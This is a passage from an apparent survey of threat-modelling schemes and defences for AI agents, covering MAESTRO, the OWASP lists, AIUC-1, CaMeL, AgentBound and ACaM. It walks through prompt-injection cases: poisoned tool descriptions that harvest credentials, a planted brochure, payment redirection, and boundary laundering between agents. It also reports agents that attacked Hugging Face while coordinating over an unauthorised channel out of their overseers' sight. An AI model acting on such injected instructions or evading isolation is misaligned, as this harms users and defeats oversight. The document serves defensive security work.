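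Like the old layers, the new domains group components by what they do and don't show who can write to them.

### What each OWASP document does

OWASP began publishing guidance on agents in the same month as MAESTRO. It has three main documents on threats:

| Document | Date | What an analyst gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* | February 2025; version 1.1 in December 2025 | A numbered catalogue of threats, a series of questions for deciding which ones apply, and playbooks of defences |
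| *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modelling Guide* | April 2025 | A procedure for finding those threats in a system with several agents |
| *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* | 9 December 2025 | A short list of the most critical risks, with defences |

An analyst would use the catalogue for the details. The planted brochure, for example, involves goal manipulation (T6) when the planner obeys it, memory poisoning (T1) when the planner saves the note, and tool misuse (T2) when the contract goes out. The catalogue links each threat to a playbook, such as the one for preventing memory poisoning. Schneider points out that OWASP leaves many weaknesses in document retrieval to its separate list for language model applications, so a team that uses only the agent catalogue may overlook how the brochure entered the system.

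The April guide uses MAESTRO. *MAESTRO*, an online playbook based on the guide, explains that the layers complement OWASP's catalogue rather than replace it. The catalogue supplies the threats, and the layers show the analyst where to look for them. The playbook expands Huang's six steps to ten phases, including one for tracing how valuable data moves through the system.

The playbook also lists weaknesses of using several agents. One is "identity sprawl", where dozens of agents each have their own passwords and keys, and the theft of one set can expose others. Another is unclear responsibility when an agent causes harm, since the blame may be divided among the model's provider, the framework's developer, the tool's author, the company that deployed the agent and the user who made the request.

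The playbook describes MAESTRO as excessive for a single call to a model with no tools, memory or autonomy. For more complex systems, it claims that the layers will reveal threats that traditional methods miss. Schneider claims the same for zones, and both claims need the same kind of test.

### The ten risks

In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced the Top 10 on behalf of the project they help lead. They describe hundreds of contributors and a review board with members from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative.

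| Risk | What goes wrong | Incident they name |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool to do damage | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act far beyond its intended scope | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A component that the agent loads while running is malicious | GitHub MCP |
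| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards | Gemini's memory |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages mislead other agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | An error spreads and grows through automated steps | None |
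| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent conceals what it does or pursues goals of its own | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say these risks are "not theoretical", but they name no incident for four of the ten. Two of those four, ASI07 and ASI08, are the ones that most involve several agents working together. Such attacks may still be possible, but the list is better supported for single agents like the company assistant.

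The categories also overlap. The announcement gives the GitHub MCP case as an example of a poisoned component. But the GitHub server that Willison describes was a legitimate tool, and the danger came from the public issues it read, so an analyst could just as well file the case under ASI01. The choice matters if the team looks up defences by category, because checking a tool's supplier won't stop a stranger from writing in a public issue.

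Most OWASP entries describe one kind of failure, so an attack with several steps gets several tags. ASI08 comes closest to describing movement. Snyk's training course *Cascading Failures* explains that ASI08 covers how a defect spreads across agents or sessions, while the original defect belongs under another heading. In the example of the supplier's false archive address, the saved note falls under ASI06. ASI08 would also apply if the note then affected many sessions or other agents. The tag would record that the error spread, but not which way it went.

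### ATFAA's five domains

A smaller scheme, the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA), sorts threats by the property of an agent that they exploit. Schneider uses it to explain findings to people outside the security team, and these examples follow his:

| Domain | Example |
|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture vulnerabilities | The model treats a retrieved document as a trusted instruction |
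| Temporal persistence threats | A tool changes after the company has approved it |
| Operational execution vulnerabilities | A tool call reaches stored credentials |
| Trust boundary violations | One agent accepts another's message without checking it |
| Governance circumvention | An attack avoids the step where a person would have to approve it |

ATFAA has a companion, SHIELD, with six groups of defences.

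### One finding in every scheme

In Schneider's MCP scenario, a tool's description contains a hidden instruction that makes the planner collect a developer's credentials. The table below shows where that poisoned description falls in each scheme.

| Scheme | What the analyst asks | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Which security property fails? | Tampering with the description; elevation of privilege at the planner |
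| MAESTRO, version 1 | Which layer is it in? | Layer 3, agent frameworks |
| OWASP catalogue | What kind of threat is it? | Goal manipulation |
| OWASP Top 10 | Which major risk is it? | ASI01 for the instruction; ASI04 for the server that supplied it |
| ATFAA | Which property of agents does it exploit? | Cognitive architecture |
| Zones | Where does it enter, and where does it go next? | From Zone 1 to the plan in Zone 2, then to a tool call in Zone 3 |

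Suppose the company blocks the planner from reading any credentials. The description is still as malicious as before, so it stays in layer 3 and keeps its tags for goal manipulation and cognitive architecture. But the path to the credentials now ends in a failed tool call. The zone entry changes because it describes what the attacker can reach in this system, while the other entries mostly describe the malicious text.

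The MAESTRO layer suggests which engineers should deal with the problem, in this case those who maintain the agent's framework. The OWASP tag leads to defences that other companies have already worked out. A zone path offers neither, which supports Schneider's advice to use the schemes together.

Analysts may not agree on the labels, though. Schneider puts the hidden instruction in layer 3, but Huang lists goal manipulation in layer 7. In his table of attack steps, Schneider assigns the instruction to ATFAA's cognitive architecture domain, but in describing the same scenario he classes tool poisoning as an operational execution vulnerability. Schneider gave one attack two labels in one article, so two teams will probably disagree more often. A company that counts its findings by category should treat the totals with caution.

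The questions also overlap in part. Huang's cross-layer step and ASI08 both deal with how an attack spreads, but the analyst has to work out the route.

### From risks to certification

AIUC-1 is a standard for certifying AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It has about fifty requirements, each with numbered items of evidence. B006, for example, requires a company seeking certification to prevent unauthorised actions by its agent. The first item of evidence for B006 is a configuration that shows which services and MCP servers the agent may reach.

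Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that AIUC has accredited, says that auditors review an agent's code, settings and logs, and that AIUC runs its own tests with thousands of hostile prompts. A certificate lasts a year, with new tests every quarter. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and does part of the testing, so the value of a certificate depends heavily on one company.

Demand for such certificates may grow. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Nobody yet knows whether certified agents suffer fewer attacks. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab says AIUC-1 is still in early adoption and the field is too young for a controlled comparison (Help Net Security, *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security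 never caught up*, 2026).

In May 2026 OWASP published a crosswalk, a document that matches the entries of one list to those of another. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) describes it as working in both directions, so a company can start from a requirement and find the risks it addresses, or start from a risk in the Top 10 and find the relevant requirements. A match is primary if the requirement directly addresses the core of the risk, and secondary if it gives support.

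Schneider uses the second direction. The hidden instruction in the tool description is tagged ASI01, and the crosswalk lists six primary requirements for that tag. He selects the three that fit this step, which deal with detecting hostile input, filtering it, and preventing unauthorised actions.

This selection is necessary because the crosswalk, as Schneider quotes it, "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". For example, one of the primary requirements for ASI04, the supply chain risk, is E006, on checking suppliers. E006 covers the suppliers of AI models but doesn't require a company to check who wrote an MCP server. The company assistant could meet E006 in full without anyone having looked into the operator of the ticket server, and the risk would remain despite the match in the crosswalk.

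Schneider also warns that the crosswalk can go out of date, because AIUC revises the standard every quarter. He found that the crosswalk still cites one requirement that AIUC has retired.

### The eight gaps

OWASP's crosswalk also lists eight areas where AIUC-1 did not fully cover the defences that the Top 10 recommends. In May 2026 the standard had no dedicated requirement for four of them: communication between agents, agent identity, cascading failures and tool infrastructure. Its existing requirements needed to be expanded to cover the other four.

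Schneider compared the list with AIUC's July 2026 release. Core controls apply to every agent by default, while supplemental controls count only if the company includes them in its audit.

| Gap | Core in July | Supplemental in July | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Communication between agents | Agents verify each other's identity | Signed messages | Protection against replay, where an attacker resends a valid old message |
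| 2. Agent identity and containment | None listed | A verifiable identity for each agent; no silent inheritance of permissions | A kill switch; containment of a running agent |
| 3. Supply chain evidence | None listed | Signed code; detection of changed tool definitions | Signed descriptions of tools; version control for prompts |
| 4. Cascading failures | Limits on the rate and size of tool calls, with automatic cut-offs | None listed | Separation of the planner from the part that carries out its plans; caps on total damage |
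| 5. Tool infrastructure | A register of permitted MCP servers; a log of every tool call | A record of which agent delegated what | A check that each tool does only what it advertises |
| 6. Monitoring of the running agent | Monitoring of its actions | Isolation; policy checks before an action; scans of its settings | None listed |
| 7. Resource and cost abuse | Quotas for each tool | None listed | Control of total cost; alerts for abnormal spending |
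| 8. Fixed formats for input and output | Checks on output | Checks on what MCP tools receive and return | Fixed formats between the agent's software and the model |

The standard has improved and now covers most tool infrastructure. But the company assistant could still get a certificate without a fingerprint check on the ticket tool's description or alerts for abnormal spending.

Schneider therefore advises teams to record which attack path each control blocks. Otherwise someone who later compares the company's controls with the standard may remove the fingerprint check because no core requirement mentions it.

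### Do the gaps lie on zone boundaries?

Schneider claims that the eight gaps "sit on the zone boundaries rather than inside the zones", and that inside a zone the standard's core controls provide most of the protection. If that were true, it would be good evidence for zones, because his boundaries would predict the weak points of a standard that other people wrote.

His own table gives each gap a boundary and one or more zones, which makes it possible to check the claim:

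| Gap | Boundary that Schneider names | Is it between two of his zones? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Communication between agents | Agent to agent | No, both sides are in Zone 5 |
| 2. Identity and containment | Agent to tool; agent to agent | Partly |
| 3. Supply chain evidence | Input to planning | Yes, Zones 1 and 2 |
| 4. Cascading failures | Planner to executor; errors building up in memory | Partly: the first is between Zones 2 and 3, the second is inside Zone 4 |
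| 5. Tool infrastructure | Planning to tool execution | Yes, Zones 2 and 3 |
| 6. Monitoring | Tool execution to infrastructure | No, infrastructure isn't one of the zones |
| 7. Resource and cost abuse | The agent loop itself; flooding across agents | No |
| 8. Fixed formats | Agent to model, in both directions | Yes, Zones 1 and 2, and Zones 2 and 3 |

Three gaps lie between zones, two partly do, and three don't. Schneider could answer that each agent has its own set of zones, so a message between agents crosses a boundary. The first gap would then support his view too. But Zone 5 would become a boundary rather than a zone, and every gap in communication between agents would support his view by definition.

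The claim about core controls has a bigger problem. The requirements that appear most often in the crosswalk's list of primary matches are B006, on unauthorised actions, and D003, on unsafe tool calls, each listed for six of the ten risks. Both restrict what the planner can do through its tools, so they control the crossing from Zone 2 to Zone 3, and both include core controls. The standard is therefore fairly strong on at least one of the boundaries where Schneider expects it to be weak. The fifth gap, which AIUC has come closest to closing, is on the same boundary.

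Schneider also assigned boundaries only to the eight gaps, not to the standard's other requirements, so there is nothing to compare the gaps with. Most controls for agents restrict what may pass from one part to another, so most gaps would probably be near a boundary even if the zones had no special significance. A fair test would have someone who doesn't know which items are gaps sort all the recommended defences, covered and missing, into "between zones" and "inside a zone". Schneider's claim would gain support if the missing defences fell between zones much more often than the covered ones.

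## Boundaries drawn on a diagram and boundaries the system enforces

A control on a zone boundary only helps if the running system enforces it. Drawing a line on a diagram between the company assistant's planner and its mail tool does not restrict what passes between them.

Suppose the company decides that contracts must never go to unknown addresses. The developer could write this rule into the planner's standing instructions, but the model would then read it in the same input as a stranger's mail and might follow either. The developer could instead make the mail tool reject any address that isn't on a list, whatever the model had read. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that many agents receive their security rules as text that later text can override.

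An architect can tell the two kinds of boundary apart by assuming that the planner requests the most harmful action it can, then looking for a component outside the model that would block that action. If there is none, the boundary exists only on the diagram.

### Does the model set the boundaries?

In a February 2026 article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Steven Leath and Ken Huang claim that zone diagrams no longer fit AI agents. They argue that traditional threat modelling works because trust boundaries in ordinary software hardly change, whereas an agent's boundaries are "dynamic and defined by the LLM's behavior at runtime". If so, a zone diagram could be wrong as soon as the agent starts work.

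After one message from a user, the model might read a file, run a command, query a database and send the results to an outside address. Leath and Huang say that each action crosses a different boundary and that the model decides which ones to cross. This supports a narrower claim, that the boundaries exist before the model chooses and only the route varies. For example, if the company assistant has no credential for the payroll database, it cannot open that database, whatever instructions an email contains.

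Pirch and colleagues argue that agents should be designed with the model treated as completely untrusted, so the software around it must enforce the system's security rules even when an attacker controls what the model writes.

Leath and Huang are right, though, that in many existing agents the model's behaviour is the only limit on what the agent can do. They report scanning dozens of codebases and finding that, in most of them, user input reached the model and the model's output reached the tools with almost no checks, so that several of MAESTRO's layers formed "a single implicit trust domain". Their article promotes their own scanner, TITO, and gives no count of the agents with this problem. The developers of these agents could add the missing checks.

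Their claim is strongest for agents that can change themselves. OpenClaw and similar agents can modify their own code and install new skills, which are add-ons that describe how to do a task and may include programs. An enforced boundary stays fixed only if the agent can't alter whatever enforces it. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, an attacker could overwrite OpenClaw's source code and change the configuration of both OpenClaw and IronClaw, a more security-focused alternative.

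### Agents compared with operating systems

An operating system runs programs for users who may make mistakes or have bad intentions. Its core, the kernel, controls access to files and devices without trying to predict what users will do. Programs have to request that access through a fixed set of calls. Pirch and colleagues compare the language model to the user, the agent's runtime to the kernel, and tools to those calls.

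They identify three boundaries in an agent:

| Boundary | What it separates |
|---|---|
| Network | The outside world from the agent; a gateway controls who may send it messages |
| Kernel | The agent's core from what the model can use directly, such as tools and session logs |
| File system | The agent's core from the files of the computer it runs on |

In many OpenClaw-style agents, these boundaries exist mainly on the diagram. The model interface, tools, memory and file access all run in one trust domain, with no separately privileged component between them. Successive tool calls also share the model's context, whereas an operating system isolates each program's memory.

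Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four agents, using a malicious skill or messages from another user. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three trials:

| Agent | Design | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security as a main goal | 7 | 5 | 4 |
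| Nanobot | Very small core program | 7 | 8 | 1 |

A container limits which files and network addresses the program inside it can reach. NemoClaw's container prevented attackers from stealing stored credentials, changing the agent's configuration or fetching arbitrary web pages. But all five attacks on the separation between users, skills and memory still worked, because everything inside the container could reach everything else. An architect who draws one boundary around all of a company's machines would have the same problem, even if the company enforced that boundary perfectly.

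All four agents let one user extract another user's data and sent messages to people they shouldn't have contacted. The researchers used recommended settings and, for the main tests, one open-weight model. They left out coding agents, whose makers usually control the environment more tightly, so the results don't show that every agent is built this way.

Operating-system defences don't solve the confused deputy problem. A container can reduce the number of files a hijacked planner reaches, but it can't distinguish a request prompted by the employee from one prompted by a stranger.

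### Enforcing limits on tool servers

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies the permission system of Android phones to MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific permissions within those kinds, such as access to one folder or one web address. The server then runs in a container that blocks all other access. The server's code doesn't need to change, and the model has no part in the decision.

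The researchers had language models write the manifests from the source code of 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' maintainers, who accepted 17 and rejected four. Another four were still under discussion, and 71 got no reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based only on the 21 manifests that maintainers accepted or rejected.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated versions matched 96.4% of the entries, but only 28 of the 48 manifests were identical. Of the 29 mismatches, 23 were permissions that the model had left out. Those mistakes are safer because a server without a permission it needs will fail and someone will notice. The other six were surplus permissions, which are worse because the server works normally while having access it doesn't need.

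The researchers then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound blocked all the attacks on eight, some on a ninth, and none on the other five. It added less than a millisecond to the average operation and a few hundred milliseconds to server startup.

One of the attacks AgentBound missed came from a server that tells the time. The server's description contained an instruction to redirect payments that the agent made through a different server. The time server accessed nothing forbidden, and the payment server contacted its usual address, so both stayed within their manifests. The harm came from the planner, which AgentBound doesn't control.

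For the company assistant, AgentBound could restrict the mail tool to the company's mail service. That would stop altered code in the tool from sending data straight to an attacker's server, but the tool could still send an ordinary email to the rival firm, because AgentBound limits network addresses and not recipients. AgentBound also can't contain the ticket server, which runs on another organisation's machines.

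### Keeping outside text away from the planner

CaMeL enforces the boundary that containers can't, between the employee's request and a stranger's text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside content. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
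2. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps emails and other results in variables that the privileged model never sees.
3. If a step requires reading outside text, for example to summarise it, the program passes the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The software records where each value came from and can check a policy before each tool call.

A supplier might ask about a delivery date and hide a request for the tender price in the same email. The program would find the email, look up the order, have the quarantined model draft a reply, and then send it. No step in the program opens the tender file, and the hidden text can't add one.

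The text can still affect values inside the program. If the program takes the reply address from the email, an attacker may be able to choose the recipient. The policies in step 4 are meant to catch this, so someone still has to decide who may receive which data. CaMeL also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description could influence the program from the start.

This protection makes the agent less useful, because the privileged model can't plan a task defined in someone's mail. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's overall loss of usefulness on AgentDojo as comparatively modest, though a company whose staff often make such requests would probably notice it more.

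They also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several protected agents work together. In their demonstration, one agent reads a database of job applicants, a second coordinates the work, and a third sends messages. A hidden instruction in the database does not affect the first two agents, because it never reaches their privileged models. But the coordinating agent includes a summary of the data in its request to the third. The third agent treats the whole request as its user's instruction, so the hidden text reaches its privileged model, which sends the applicants' details to an outsider.

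Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Similarly, a summary can drop the label showing that text came from a stranger. They also show that, under a mild assumption, the problem affects every system of this type with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data.

The proposed solution gives agents two separate channels, one for trusted instructions and one for values derived from outside data. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the first. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% with the two channels. The fall from 0.2% to zero is small, so the demonstration is better evidence for the second channel than the averages are. The tests included no policies for step 4, so the figures only measure how well the choice and order of tool calls were protected.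 The two channels made the system somewhat less useful, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

The company assistant has only one agent, but its notes could cause the same failure. If the privileged model reads an earlier note as part of its trusted instructions, a stranger's sentence in that note bypasses the separation.

FIDES, another design of this kind, labels data and enforces policies based on those labels. It moves text out of the planner's context and into a labelled variable when the text is less trustworthy than what the context already holds. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), FIDES works only if the existing data has labels. AgentDojo's data has none, so the researchers had to infer them from the tasks before testing FIDES.

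A company would likewise have to label its own mail, documents and notes. A zone diagram that divides Zone 1 by author is a reasonable first draft of those labels. The drawn boundary then shows developers what to enforce.

### Channels nobody drew

An architect can only ask for controls on the flows in the diagram. The company assistant's diagram has about twelve flows. When Leath and Huang ran TITO on an assistant with five tools, the scanner found 169. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a scanner lists small flows in the code that an architect would combine into one arrow. Nobody reports having checked all 169, either. Still, a hand-drawn diagram probably omits some flows.

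*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tools. The first saves a credential in memory that all the tools share. The second copies the shared memory to a log file, and the third uploads the log to an outside debugging service. Each tool does something reasonable, but together they send the credential to a company that never needed it. The data doesn't pass through the planner, so an architect who drew only the planner's calls to each tool would miss the route.

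ACaM finds such routes by reading an agent's source code before the agent runs. It lists the tools and the channels between them, including files and shared memory, and marks the data in each channel as public, internal or secret. Fixed rules trace the data, and a language model is used only for questions that need judgement, such as whether a condition in the code checks someone's privileges. Its answers can't overrule what the rules have established. ACaM assumes that the agent's own model might call any tool in any order. This also answers Leath and Huang, because the code limits the possible routes even though the model picks one at runtime.

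Santra and colleagues tested ACaM on 24 agents they had annotated by hand, including 14 in which they had planted leaks. ACaM scored 98.3% for identifying what each component could do, on a measure that penalises both missed and false findings. It scored 0.980 out of 1 for reconstructing the planted leaks, compared with 0.903 for the best approach that used a language model alone. The language models usually identified the start and end of a leak correctly but left out steps in between, and they got the full sequence wrong 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM.

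On 43 unmodified agents, ACaM found 123 paths by which an attacker could run code or obtain credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all of them existed in the code. It also found about 1,700 routes for indirect prompt injection, which another language model checked. An architect can conclude little from a list that long except that blocking every route is hopeless and that limits on the tools matter more.

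ACaM doesn't block anything itself. It reads only Python, and it can't examine code that an agent adds later or a remote service like the ticket server. The researchers suggest using its results to write the policies that enforcement systems need.

Some channels don't appear in the agent's code either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. A diagram based on that intention would have shown no flow between them, so an analyst going through the zones would have found nothing to examine in Zone 5.

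A missing arrow can mean that engineers blocked a route or that nobody thought of it. An architect can find out which by asking, for each direction without an arrow, what would stop data from passing. The company assistant has eight components and 56 possible directions between them, of which about 44 have no arrow and need a question. The architect won't find a component that is missing from the diagram this way, such as an unknown message board. A container that blocks all connections except the approved ones gives some protection against unknown components too, as long as the approved connections can't carry the same messages.

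The company assistant has a channel that passes this test. Zone 5 is empty because each employee's assistant works alone. But every assistant can send email and read its user's mailbox, so one assistant can send a message that a colleague's assistant can read. The colleague's address will be on the list of permitted recipients. A stranger who hijacks one assistant could use it to send instructions to the others by internal email.

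## What comparisons of the methods have measured

Some methods might be more likely than others to help an analyst notice that one hijacked agent can send instructions to the others. Measuring the difference requires a list of threats that really exist in a system and a fair way to decide whether an analysis found them, and both are hard to get.

### An automated STRIDE analysis of payment agents

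Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO to list 48 threats to Google's payments protocol, then tested how many of them a STRIDE analysis would find. They used STRIDE-GPT, a program in which a language model applies STRIDE to a written description of a system. They ran it once for each of five ways to deploy the protocol, such as a marketplace or a tool server that buyer and seller share. The descriptions left out MAESTRO's terms and the 48 threats.

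The five runs produced 124 threats. A second language model compared each of the 48 listed threats with all 124. It rated a match "full" if STRIDE-GPT had covered the affected part, the failure, its effect and the relevant conditions. It rated a match "partial" if STRIDE-GPT had found the main failure and its effect but missed some detail specific to the protocol.

| Family of threats | Full | Partial | Missed | Total |
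|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating what the agent understands or agrees to | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Acting under someone else's authority | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Corrupting software, tools or the way agents find each other | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Reusing or confusing the state of a transaction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Hiding who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **All** | **19** | **13** | **16** | **48** |

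STRIDE-GPT covered two-thirds of the list at least partly, and 40% fully. It did best on false authority, which is unsurprising because spoofing is one of STRIDE's six categories.

The program did worst on responsibility threats, missing four of seven, even though STRIDE has a category for them, repudiation. Five of the seven concern missing or destroyed evidence, such as an absent audit trail. An analyst checking for repudiation should look for these. The paper doesn't list which threats were missed, but at least two of the four must be of this kind. Some of the misses therefore probably come from how the program applied STRIDE and not from a gap in its categories.

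The program may also have stopped too early. Four of the five runs produced exactly 24 threats, or four per STRIDE category if they were evenly spread, which suggests that it was aiming for a set number. Aviv and colleagues identify seven roles, two communication channels and two kinds of stored data that an attacker could target. If an analyst treated these as processes, flows and stores, STRIDE per element would require 54 checks.

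The scoring could have helped or hurt STRIDE-GPT. The judging model could count several of STRIDE-GPT's threats together as covering one listed threat, so it sometimes made the connections that critics say STRIDE leaves out. STRIDE-GPT also received the definitions of the protocol's stages and security properties that the researchers had used for their own list. On the other hand, the researchers checked all the full and partial verdicts by hand but not the misses. Two outside experts confirmed that the 16 missed threats were real and distinct from the others, but did not check whether STRIDE-GPT had found them.

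A larger problem is that the study compares people using one method with a program using another. The researchers studied the protocol closely and built working attacks on it, while the program read a description once for each deployment. The researchers also used more than MAESTRO's layers, including four types of attacker, six attacker goals and the stages of a transaction. Any of these differences could explain why their list was longer.

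Running an automated MAESTRO tool in the same way would have helped separate the effect of the method from the effect of the effort put into applying it. Aviv and colleagues decided against the official MAESTRO Analyzer because it uses the framework behind their own list and so would not be independent. That is a sensible reason not to use it as the only comparison, but it would have been useful as a second one. If the Analyzer had also missed a third of the list, the result would be weak evidence about STRIDE.

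None of STRIDE-GPT's 124 threats fell outside the researchers' list. This suggests that careful people using MAESTRO miss little that an automated STRIDE analysis would catch. It is weaker evidence about what a skilled person using STRIDE would add.

### Finding the parts of an attack or the whole attack

Coverage of a list also doesn't test Schneider's main complaint, that analysts find the steps of an attack without seeing how they combine. Another of the demonstrations by Aviv and colleagues shows the difference. A user asks a shopping agent to buy a camera for no more than $50 and then leaves it to finish the purchase alone. Three things go wrong:

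1. A software update loosens the instructions of the sub-agent that should warn the user about amounts over the limit.
2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80.
3. The merchant's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and leaves out who may receive the money.

Before leaving, the user sees a request to approve a spending limit of $80 with no restriction on the payee. The request describes this as headroom for the checkout, and no warning appears, so the user agrees. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

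The researchers' list has a separate entry for each of these three faults, so a program that found all three would get full marks even without identifying that they combine into an attack. Finding only the second fault might still lead a company to block the attack, because the attack needs all three.

Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner to check implementations for their threats, and tested it on their own system. One part checks the code and settings, another compares what different roles expect from the same transaction, and a third tries attacks. With all three parts running, the scanner found 14 of 18 cases. Only the comparison of roles found the lookalike tool name.

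In one of the four cases the scanner missed, several sub-agents each take a valid step, but the steps add up to more than the user authorised. All three parts of the scanner missed this threat in all five runs, although the scanner was designed around a MAESTRO list. Schneider says component reviews also overlook this kind of threat. This is only one case on one test system, but it shows that a tool can miss a threat that is on its list.

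### Sixteen frameworks scored against 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues compared published guidance on a much larger scale, scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems with several agents. They used a language model to generate about 1,700 candidate threats from an 86-chapter technical description of such systems, each with an explanation of why it differed from the risks of a single model. A specialist with an NVIDIA certification in agent systems reviewed the candidates, and the researchers grouped them into the final 193.

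A framework scored 1 on an item if it gave minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific defence. An item counted as covered if it scored at least 2. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative covered the most items, 65.3%, followed by a toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office (CDAO) and the ATFAA threat scheme with its SHIELD defences, both at 62.2%. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covered 52.8%.

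| Category | Number of items | Best framework | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' use of tools | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 |
| Data leakage | 34 | CDAO | 1.71 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, CDAO and MITRE ATLAS | 2.14 |
| Identity and origin | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | CDAO | 1.68 |
| Exploiting trust | 34 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.09 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 1.83 |
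| Workflow design | 16 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.06 |

According to the paper's abstract, no framework covers a majority of any category. This contradicts OWASP's 65.3%, because a framework that covered half or less of every category couldn't cover more than half of the whole list. The averages also contradict it. With a maximum score of 3, OWASP can average 2.16 on identity only if it covers at least 58% of those items. The abstract may misstate a different point in the paper, that no category has meaningful coverage from a majority of frameworks.

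Most of OWASP's coverage is indirect. It has a direct and specific defence for only 28 of the 193 items (14.5%), so a company that reads 65.3% as the share of threats it would be protected against would badly overestimate its safety.

The total also depends on how many items each category has. Injection, the main threat in this kind of system, has seven items and makes up less than 4% of the total. Data leakage, non-determinism and the exploitation of trust have 34 items each and together make up more than half. If the language model had generated more kinds of injection and fewer kinds of leakage, the ranking might have been different.

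The 16 frameworks covered non-determinism worst of all the categories, with an average score of 1.23. A non-deterministic model can respond differently to the same input. This makes an agent hard to test, because a run without errors doesn't guarantee that the next one will be safe. Five items scored 1 with every framework. Two of them concern non-determinism in specialised planning algorithms that an ordinary office assistant may not use. Another, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is a catch-all that no framework could address directly.

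The study is little help in choosing between STRIDE, MAESTRO and zones. The 16 frameworks it scored did not include STRIDE or Schneider's zones, and MAESTRO has no score of its own because it is part of OWASP's set of five documents. The makers of another entry, Cisco's scanner for a protocol between agents, also used MAESTRO to assess the protocol's risks. The scores measure whether a document gives advice on known threats. STRIDE gives an analyst questions for finding threats, so it would probably score badly even if a good analyst could use it to find most of the threats on the list.

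### Other lists give other scores

OWASP scores much lower in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), which compares twelve defences for agents that use MCP. The entry labelled "OWASP" gets 17%, half the score of the best defence. The weakest area overall is data leaking from one tool server to another, where no defence formally confines the data. Neither OWASP percentage is much use without the list it was measured against. This paper's list covers a tool protocol and the other covers whole systems of agents, so the two scores don't contradict each other.

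*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) proposes threats that OWASP's guide leaves out. One arises when a monitor rewrites the messages between agents to stop them from coordinating secretly, which may remove context that the receiving agent needs. Another arises when an agent reads text from several agents with different roles and mixes them up. These additions are useful, but they were selected because OWASP's guide omits them, so the guide would score close to zero if it were measured against them.

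A list derived from one method is similarly biased when researchers use it to test another. A fairer list would come from attacks people have carried out on a working system, whatever method they used to think of them.

### A MAESTRO analysis with two working attacks

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) used MAESTRO on a working prototype of an agent that watches a computer network for attacks. They listed ten threats, rated each from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation, and multiplied the ratings to get a risk score between 1 and 27. Overloading the agent scored highest, at 27.

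They then carried out two attacks. In the first, they replayed recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets per second, which increased the time between the agent's dashboard updates from the usual seven or eight seconds to more than 13. In the second, they added 20 false reports of serious attacks to the agent's history file. The agent concluded that it was under heavy attack and recorded traffic for much longer than usual, which slowed its analysis.

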